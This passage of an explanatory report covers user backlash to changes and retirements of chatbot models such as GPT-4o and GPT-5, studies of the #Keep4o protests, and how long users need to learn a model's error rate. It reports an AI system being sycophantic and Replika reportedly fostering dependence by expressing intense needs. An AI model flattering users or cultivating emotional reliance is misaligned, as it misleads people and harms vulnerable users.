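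In this case, a few testers' vague impression was a better guide than the measurements, although users' impressions of a model are often wrong, as the face-recognition experiment showed. People may like a flattering answer when they get it, so a new version can do well in a test of user preference because of the fault that testers should be looking for.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, and would add an "alpha" testing phase. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, and conceded that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

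Willison (2025) had called that first statement thin, but he compared the fuller explanation to a good report on a service outage. He also noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. So the assistant that users tried to save a few months later had already changed several times under the same name.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI said GPT-5 followed instructions better and made things up less often. The new model was also less sycophantic, and many users found it cold. One Reddit user, quoted in Digital Trends' *'I lost my only friend'*, was used to getting a cheerful little paragraph and now got a single sentence.

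Some complaints were about collaboration more than companionship. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5's downgrades*, a user who liked to brainstorm said GPT-4o could explore one idea in depth, then another, and then connect them, while GPT-5 got stuck on the first. The same user thought GPT-5's reasoning was solid for math and engineering. An average over many tasks could therefore show an improvement even though the model got worse at this person's main use.

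Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) says it returned as the default, but TechRadar and other accounts describe an option that subscribers could select. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5's manner, saying that the model had felt too formal and would now add small touches such as "good question". Digital Trends' *OpenAI just made GPT-5 friendlier, but will that stop user complaints?* reports little difference beyond more emojis. It also quotes a user who had lost GPT-4.5 as a friend, which OpenAI had also removed, so the attachment was not limited to GPT-4o.

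### Measuring the reaction on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues studied both events in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026). They collected 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT communities on Reddit, from the 30 days before and after each change. A language model classified each post's sentiment and main emotion, and flagged mentions of a changed or lost AI, mental health problems, and wanting the old version back. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand.

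The table combines figures from the Harvard Gazette and El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?*. The effect sizes are changes measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Effect size for sadness | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Effect size for mental health problems | 1.72 | 0.63 |
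| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

In the Replika community, negative posts were above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days. The very large effect sizes probably come from comparing daily shares of posts, as in an earlier analysis of the Replika change. If so, they measure how clearly the days before and after the change differed, not how sad a typical user became.

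De Freitas and colleagues expected a stronger reaction from Replika's users because the app is built around intimate relationships. OpenAI had advertised the launch of GPT-5 beforehand and restored the old model within days, whereas Replika's change came without warning. ChatGPT users were also complaining about tighter message limits, so some of the rise in their negative posts was unrelated to personality.

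People who post on Reddit are a self-selected group who probably use these products more than most. The mix of people posting can also change after an update. If a community had 1,000 posts and 130 were negative, 400 extra complaints from people who don't usually post would raise the negative share to 38%, even if no regular poster had changed their mind. The researchers measured the words in posts and did not assess anyone clinically. De Freitas expects the average user to react in the same direction but less strongly. He says his team can't tell how much of the effect comes from users' own circumstances, such as having few friends offline.

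The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion, a favorite app, a video game character, a voice assistant, a car, a brand and a pet. They expected to grieve more for the companion than for anything else except the pet. Some also reported feeling closer to the companion than to a friend. People are often poor at predicting their own grief, but the survey and the posts both suggest that the more a user regarded the AI as a relationship rather than a product, the greater the loss.

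### What the #Keep4o posts were about

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines what the protesters wanted, using 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded its themes.

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment, such as friendship or emotional support | 402 | 27% |
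| Dependence on the model for work | 192 | 13% |
| Both | 93 | 6.3% |

Some users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, developed prompts for it and built work processes around its output. One called its sudden removal a huge blow to a creative business. Others mourned a named companion. A user whose assistant was called Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui", so keeping the name and the app would not have helped that user.

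Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment, which suggests that some people valued the model as a colleague. About two-thirds of all the posts expressed neither theme. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages are shares of posts, not of people. The posts also came only from users who cared enough to join a protest.

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Of the posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Such language did not go with more expressions of grief. But only 31 posts were in the "forced" group, 16 of which mentioned rights, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. It fits psychological research in which people resist a restriction more when it is openly imposed than when it arises passively.

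The reaction also differed by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analyzed 150 posts from August 8 and 9, more than 90% of them from X. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed attachment to the model, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. English posts contained more insults, criticism of OpenAI and jokes. Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing research that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships, and people in Western countries more as separate individuals.

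The difference may have other explanations. Naito put 32% of the English posts in a category for memes and other unclassifiable material, compared with 14% of the Japanese ones. Excluding that category still leaves a large gap, with attachment appearing in 91% of the Japanese posts and 56% of the English ones. The two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT, neither of which the study recorded.

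Naito was the only human coder of the posts, and a GPT-5 model was the second coder. The paper reports an agreement of 0.82 after correcting for chance. But the two coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so their agreement was 82% before any correction, and the corrected figure must be lower.

### Had the models changed as users said?

Keeman and Keeman tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

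| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but gave more of the advice that a chatbot should leave to professionals. Some conversations showed larger gaps than the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68. Each of these comparisons is based on five runs per model.

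The empathy result is weak evidence against the users' complaints. Keeman and Keeman tested the smallest GPT-5 model through OpenAI's API, while the protesters were using ChatGPT, which had its own version of GPT-4o. They also told all three models to be warm in the system prompt, which would tend to hide a difference in default warmth. Every average score was close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences. The first author's company makes the AI judge, and nobody had yet checked its scores against human experts.

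The scores also don't measure what many users missed. The judge rated whether replies recognized and validated a person's feelings, while the complaints were about short answers, missing exclamation points and a flat tone. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which people rated GPT-4's replies as about 31% more empathetic than ones written by humans, largely because of the model's flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. An update can remove these without making the model worse at recognizing distress.

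Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more, but their data give this little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63. o4-mini's varied most of all, yet users did not become similarly attached to it, which Keeman and Keeman explain by saying that few ChatGPT users talked to it. GPT-4o's crisis detection scores did vary more than twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, but users are unlikely to notice when a model misses a crisis.

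The users were probably right that the style had changed, since OpenAI accepted that GPT-5 had felt too formal. Some also concluded that the new model understood people in distress less well, but they were probably wrong.

### Legitimate loss or unhealthy reliance

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the backlash from users. Jaime Banks, who studied users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, regards their grief as a response to a real loss. She warned in an article from Syracuse University iSchool that people may grieve deeply without support if others don't recognize that loss. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself, because a sense of security can make people more resilient. On this view, the harm comes from the company's power to change the companion at will. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*,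 add that users get no closure when an update ends such a relationship, and that no platform has designed a deliberate ending. They expect more relationships to end this way as regulators require companies to protect vulnerable users.

Others see the distress as a sign that people relied too much on the chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists possible signs of compulsive use that resemble those of addiction, including preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal. The paper also allows that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing access, and a matter of consumer protection. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence, but a questionnaire that finds dependence in three-quarters of users may be measuring ordinary regular use. The review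 also cites evidence that Replika may have encouraged dependence by expressing intense needs and demands. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, Fortune, 2026) reports on a growing body of research suggesting that chatbots don't cure loneliness.

The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* found that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AIs as a clinical disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a separate review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but did not show that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

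Grief alone doesn't show that users depended on a chatbot in an unhealthy way, because people also grieve for pets and friends. Researchers would need to know how users were living before the update, such as whether they were avoiding other people or losing sleep because of the chatbot. Posts written in the days after a change rarely contain this information.

The disagreement matters mainly for whether a provider should make a change, and less for how. De Freitas recommends that companies minimize updates that alter a model's warmth. Following this advice strictly would have discouraged OpenAI from making GPT-5 less flattering, and restoring GPT-4o brought back a model that may be worse at noticing when a young user is in danger. Naito describes the same problem from the provider's side, where users' attachment to a model can make a safety fix so unpopular that the company delays it. But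 even a provider that wants to reduce attachment has no good reason to do it overnight, since a sudden loss can distress users whether or not their reliance was healthy.

### ChatGPT merges Chat and Work

In late 2026, OpenAI began merging Chat with Work, ChatGPT's mode for completing tasks, for a limited group of Pro subscribers. According to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026), OpenAI planned to include more users in December. Anthropic had similarly merged its Claude chatbot and Cowork service into one app in September.

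One of the first users to receive the merged version complained of losing a carefully crafted personality, and disliked the new version's constant offers of further help and lists of options. This loss differs from the one in August 2025 because users had shaped the personality themselves and OpenAI was not withdrawing the product. TechRadar found that selecting "Latest" in the list of models was a workaround, but could not say how long it would last.

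The merger also combined the two modes' usage limits, so a long coding task now uses up messages a subscriber might have wanted for conversation. Chats with Instant, the fastest mode, don't count towards the limit. Some of the anger is therefore about price and access, and nobody has yet published a count that separates these complaints from those about tone. TechRadar's reporter struggled to find anyone who had the merged version and liked it, but satisfied users have less reason to post.

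Several of these users did not describe ChatGPT as a friend. One was looking for alternatives because of the shared limits and a distrust of Instant's answers, and regretted that ChatGPT was becoming a work product instead of the smartest possible personal assistant. Another wrote that Chat users want someone to talk to about philosophy, hobbies and relationships, not a more efficient worker. TechRadar's reporter noted that people can enjoy a good conversation with ChatGPT without any emotional attachment to it. Such users are complaining about a kind of quality that tests of completed tasks don't measure.

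## Retiring a model that people still use

Subscribers who dislike an update can sometimes go back to an older model in ChatGPT's menu. Retirement, the withdrawal of a model from a product or programming interface, ends that option. It also makes the replacement harder to check, because customers can no longer send the same prompts to both versions and count how many only the old one answers correctly.

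### Why providers withdraw models

When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, it explained that retiring old models "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because the old model's requests move to a newer model, which also needs chips. Retirement frees capacity only if the old model uses more compute per answer or its servers are partly idle.

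Idle servers add to the cost of keeping an unpopular model. A large model has to stay loaded on a group of chips to answer promptly, however few requests arrive. If a provider keeps enough chips for 100 requests a second and receives five, 95% of that capacity is wasted. A model with enough devoted users to keep its servers busy wastes much less. Spare chips are also worth more when demand for new models is growing. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April 20 and November 22, 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

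Old models also take up staff time, because someone has to test each one against new kinds of misuse, fix its faults and keep it working when the provider changes its chips or software. A long list of models can also confuse customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives reliability and easier choice as the reasons for ending access to a group of older models in April 2026.

A newer model may also be safer. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal finding that GPT-6.2 followed the company's safety policy in 91% to 94% of challenging conversations, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. But these figures do not cover GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI was retiring.

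### What customers have to rebuild

Retiring a model can stop a customer's software completely. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 in its programming interface, or API, for December 11, 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that OpenAI does not redirect requests to another model, so any program that still requests GPT-5 will get an error. Changing the model name in the program is often enough to fix this, but some settings no longer work. For example, GPT-5 accepted a reasoning effort of "minimal", which two of the three suggested replacements don't offer.

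The replacement can also cost more. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1.00 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5.00 per million output tokens instead of $2.00. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million would pay $1,500 instead of $450. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, but the company would have to find out whether it was good enough for the task.

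OpenAI changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 during the notice period. Its documentation listed GPT-6.1 Sol on November 18, but by December 1 TecAdmin was listing GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers who had finished testing GPT-6.1 Sol had to decide whether to test the newer model too.

When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that companies have fine-tuned from it. It plans to retire two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. On January 6, it will stop letting customers start new training jobs on its self-serve platform, so a company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o has to start training any replacement there before then.

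Users can rewrite and test their prompts for a new model, but a working relationship is harder to transfer. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* reports that after OpenAI announced GPT-5.6's retirement, one user called the model a creative partner and another compared losing it to losing a friend. Others argued that copying documents and settings to a new model would not reproduce the pace of conversation or the feel of writing with the old one.

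### The end of GPT-4o

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o to subscribers in August 2025, Altman assured them of ample notice before any retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, giving them 15 days' notice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given three months' notice for the GPT-5 models it removed the same day.

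OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because it had improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is hard to interpret because only paying subscribers could choose the model, and OpenAI did not say whether the figure was a share of all users or only of subscribers. If it was a share of all users, and 5% of them were subscribers, then 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o each day. With 100 million daily users, even 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

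OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions) until April 3. For everyone else, OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models. A user could open an old conversation, see all its earlier messages, and receive the next reply from a different model.

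OpenAI also removed the final version of GPT-4o from the API on February 17, 2026, after about three months' notice according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Developers had access to this version, the one used in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot, but it had not done so when *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviewed the model's history.

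The newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so developers who wanted the version people had been using in ChatGPT could get only one without the 2025 updates. OpenAI will shut down that snapshot too in January 2027.

### GPT-5.6 and the rule of two generations

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and set its retirement for December 23. The company said it would generally retire models that are "two generations back", which gives subscribers a rough way to predict when they will lose a model. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) reported in September that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on October 14, shortly after GPT-6 had become the second model to follow it. GPT-5.6 reached the same position when GPT-6.2 arrived.

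Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counted hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6. Many were about the quality of the work. Users said that GPT-6 summarized too much and lost nuance, and some found GPT-5.6 more reliable for cybersecurity. In a post quoted by TechRadar, one user wrote that no newer model came close for security research. The user did not specify in the post whether the new models knew less or refused more often. A refusal may be a deliberate safety measure, but the researcher loses a tool in both cases.

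In OpenAI's own tests, the replacement, GPT-6.2, followed instructions on especially difficult prompts 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, unwire.hk reports. Neither this result nor the complaints show whether GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-5.6 at a particular person's work. Users could test that by running their own tasks on both models, but only until December 23.

### What the #Keep4o posts asked for

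The largest study of objections to a model's retirement is Wu's analysis of 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final withdrawal in February 2026. Lai's earlier study covered only nine days and English.

Wu wrote definitions for each type of reason and demand, then had GPT-4o mini apply them. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

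| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Posts | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 8,403 | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 7,002 | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 6,448 | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 5,763 | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history of work | 2,597 | 11% |

Trust was the most common reason, but most of the posts that gave a reason didn't mention it. It appeared in about 15% of all classifiable posts. Lai found attachment in 27% of posts, though the two studies defined their categories differently. The categories also overlap, since 63% of the posts about personal support and shared work also mentioned trust.

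Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 42% asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. About 12% asked for fairer transitions, such as longer notice or better replacements, and 3.5% wanted OpenAI to preserve old versions or let people run them independently. Another 13% objected to the way people described GPT-4o's users, and 1% sought compensation or similar redress. OpenAI probably made the reaction worse by asking the model to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5.

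Like Lai's, these figures describe a campaign, not ChatGPT's users as a whole. The average account posted about ten times, so a few prolific posters could shift the percentages. To protect privacy, Wu, an independent researcher, quotes no individual posts, so readers cannot check the coding against examples.

Checks on the coding are also incomplete, because Wu has not yet run them on the demands. For the six reasons in the table, Wu compared a second person's labels for 200 posts with the majority label from five language models, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.52 for personal support and shared work to 0.80 for "no equivalent replacement", with trust at 0.62. Anyone who wants to repeat the coding with the same model, GPT-4o mini, has until January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut it down in its API.

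### Notice periods and continued access

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users between 15 days' and about three months' notice before retiring a model. The dates below come from OpenAI's notices, including its *Model Release Notes*, and from the press reports already mentioned.

| Model | Notice | Date of withdrawal from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 days | February 13, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | About 3 months | February 13, 2026 |
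| GPT-4.5 | 30 days | June 27, 2026 |
| o3 | 90 days | August 26, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 4 weeks | October 14, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 30 days | December 23, 2026 |

API customers have firmer terms. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as those tuned for chat. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers can arrange dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

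OpenAI seems to have broken its six-month rule for GPT-4o. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the model's remaining dated snapshots, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini would shut down three months later. It gave no safety or compliance reason in its list of shutdowns. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Model retirements*, a generally available model has a retirement date 18 months after launch, and after 12 months only existing customers can use it. A customer who adopts a model in its eleventh month therefore knows that she has about seven months left, though Microsoft can retire a model early if it finds security or compliance problems.

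Organizations usually get more help with the change than individuals do. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets enterprise and education workspaces keep selected older models for a limited period. Most people who lost a familiar companion were using personal accounts and had the least time and the fewest ways to keep it.

A company that retires a model can bring it back later if it keeps the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this commitment does not promise users access to the models. OpenAI's notices about GPT-4o contain no commitment to preserve or release its weights. OpenAI publishes the weights of some other models, including two released in August 2025, two days before it replaced GPT-4o.

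### Should old models stay available longer?

Some Reddit users proposed that OpenAI keep a separate menu for old models, with usage limits or an extra charge if necessary. A charge would answer the objection about computing costs if enough people paid it. Suppose keeping one model costs $6 million a year in staff and reserve capacity. Split among 100,000 subscribers, that is $5 a month each, but split among 5,000, it is $100. Paid access could therefore work for a popular model but fail for one with only a few users, however much they value it.

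Longer notice is cheaper than permanent access, and gives people time to learn where the new model fails. Suppose a user has two tasks a week of a kind that the new model gets wrong 5% of the time. If she uses the new model for all of them, she has a 19% chance of seeing at least one mistake in two weeks, 74% in three months and 93% in six months. She can return to the old model only if she finds the problem before the notice period ends. GPT-4o's users had been able to try its successors since August 2025, but those who were happy with GPT-4o had little reason to do so until they knew OpenAI was retiring it.

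Safety is the best argument against keeping some old models. OpenAI has cited lower emotional reliance as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of crisis in Keeman and Keeman's test conversations. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in a since-deleted post, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." If a model encourages unhealthy reliance, the users who most want to keep it may include those it harms most, so demand for it is poor evidence that it is good for them.

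OpenAI's conduct weakens this argument as an explanation for the February retirement. The company did not mention safety among its reasons, had sold access to GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, and kept older snapshots in the API for another eleven months. Developers may need less protection than lonely users, but they can build companion apps on those snapshots.

A provider could instead keep the old model and add safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations to a newer one. OpenAI was already doing this in September 2025, and many of GPT-4o's supporters hated it. In Wu's sample, 21% of the posts with a demand asked OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior, including this kind of switching. Adding safeguards would not have preserved the model these users wanted.

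Publishing the weights would give users the most lasting access, since anyone with suitable hardware could run the model unchanged. But the developer could not withdraw a flawed model from people who had already downloaded it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o dangerously flattering, it could withdraw that version within days because users had no copies of their own.

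## How long learned trust stays valid when releases come fast

Knowing where a model makes mistakes is useful only while people can use that model. Companies now replace models within months, and as models improve, users need longer to learn where a new model fails.

### How quickly new models arrive

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Counting that change, the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

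These figures make the field look somewhat less stable than it is, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. The two models score 150.00 and 150.48, and each score's margin of error spans at least nine points. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

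A ChatGPT subscriber keeps the same model when another company takes the lead. Releases from her own provider affect her more, and individual companies have released new models almost as often as the lead has changed. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 came 73, 70 and 42 days after the versions before them. OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came 65 days apart on average. A customer of either company who always switches to the newest version therefore has about nine weeks with each, on average.

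Releases have continued at a similar pace since June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and its *Announcements* lists Fable 5.2 on November 9. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic also released Haiku 5.5 in October. It adds that Anthropic says the new models communicate more clearly than version 5.1, so their manner has probably changed too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra in September. ケータイ Watch's *OpenAI、新AIモデル「GPT-6.2 Astra」と「GPT-6.2 Sol」を発表* (2026) reported the next pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 18.

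### How long models last in ChatGPT

Customers don't have to switch on the day of a release, so the time until retirement is a better measure of how long they can use what they have learned. Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days and stayed in the product for 641, ignoring its brief removal in August 2025. The table compares the 641 days with the same measure for later models. The release dates for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 come from Epoch's table.

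| Model | Release | Withdrawal from ChatGPT | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | February 13, 2026 | 641 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | August 26, 2026 | 497 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 167 |

GPT-5.6 Sol will have lasted about a quarter as long as GPT-4o. A few customers had it slightly longer because a limited preview began on June 26 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

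Even these lifespans overstate how long a user's knowledge stays valid, because a model can change while keeping its name. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, about ten weeks apart. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant soon after its release to make its answers more natural and easier to read, with fewer long bulleted lists.

### How many uses it takes to justify trust

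Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to find the termination terms in contracts, and checks every answer. After n correct answers in a row, she wants to know how high the error rate could still be. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n uses is:

Chance of no errors = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the error rate is below 2%, she needs about 150 correct answers in a row.

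| Error rate to rule out | Uses without an error | Weeks at 10 uses a week | Weeks at 50 uses a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 60 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 150 | 15 | 3 |
| 1% | 300 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 | 60 |

At ten contracts a week, she would need 15 weeks to reach 150 uses. That is twice the median lead on Epoch's index and most of the 24 weeks for which GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available, so she would have nine weeks left to use what she had learned. If she always switched to the newest version, she would never reach 150 uses of any one version.

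A single error makes this much slower, because the upper bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ n and she needs about 237 uses to show an error rate below 2%. That would take almost all of the time before GPT-5.6 Sol is replaced. She is quite likely to see an error even if the model is good enough for her purpose, because a model that errs on 1% of contracts has only a 22% chance of getting 150 in a row right.

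She learns only from the answers she checks, so if she checked one in five, learning would take five times as long. She also needs separate evidence for each kind of task. If her ten uses a week are split equally among five kinds, gathering enough evidence for each kind takes 75 weeks.

If a check costs c and an error that she misses costs L, accepting answers unchecked is worthwhile when the error rate is below c ÷ L. To justify trusting the model at that limit, she needs about 3 × (L ÷ c) uses without an error. If missing a clause costs 50 times as much as a check, the limit is 2% and she needs 150 uses. At ten uses a week, she gets 239 uses in 167 days, enough to justify trust only when a mistake costs less than about 80 times as much as a check. If a new model arrives every nine weeks, she gets 90 uses, enough only when a mistake costs less than about 30 times as much.

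A 95% bound is cautious, and a user who only wants the best result on average can stop checking earlier. If she starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, her estimate after n correct answers is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls to 2% after 48 uses, or about five weeks. That is still more than half of the nine weeks between releases. But the estimate could easily be too low, so relying on it is a bad idea if one missed clause could ruin a client.

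Heavy users and groups can also check a new model much faster. Someone who uses a model fifty times a week can confirm an error rate below 2% in three weeks. A law firm can pool its lawyers' checks, or save 150 contracts with known answers and run them all on each new model in an afternoon. The saved contracts have to resemble the firm's current work, and someone has to check the answers each time. People who use a model occasionally, for many different things, can't pool checks or build a test set like this.

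### Why better models are harder to learn

An upper bound on the error rate doesn't show the lawyer which contracts the model gets wrong. She has to see several mistakes to find a pattern. The CAJA player who worked out that the AI erred on small circles needed three costly mistakes. At an error rate of p, three mistakes take 3 ÷ p uses on average, which is 30 uses if the model errs on 10% of contracts and 300 if it errs on 1%.

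Suppose she uses GPT-5.6 Sol on ten contracts a week for the 167 days it is available. She accepts its answers until she sees the pattern in its mistakes, and she later learns of every mistake. If the model errs on 5% of contracts, she will almost certainly see three mistakes, after which she can check only the risky kind. If it errs on 1%, she has only a 43% chance of seeing three before OpenAI withdraws it.

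The better model still does her less harm, but the difference is smaller than its accuracy suggests. She accepts about three wrong answers from the model with a 5% error rate before she learns the pattern, and about two on average over the whole life of the model with a 1% error rate. Cutting the error rate to a fifth thus prevents only about a third of the wrong answers she would accept, although it also leaves her fewer contracts to check afterwards. If the next model errs on a different kind of contract, she has to learn again.

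This assumes that three mistakes are enough to reveal the pattern, as they were for one player in a simple game. Contracts differ in far more ways than colored shapes do, so she would probably need more. The errors that remain in a very good model may not follow a simple pattern, and then more experience would not help her find them.

### Carrying expectations to a new task or version

People use what they have already seen to guess how a new model will do on other tasks, which saves time if the guess is right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* showed that when the guess is wrong, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one where mistakes have serious consequences.

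*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far trust carries over between tasks. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's scripted answers had a fixed accuracy on each task. In each of 7,200 trials, the participant either accepted the AI's answer or acted alone.

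Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. The researchers regard a complete reset as the rational response, since accuracy varies between tasks. That seems too strict, because a system good at one task may well be better than average at others. Carrying over about a third of the difference may be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the tasks have little in common.

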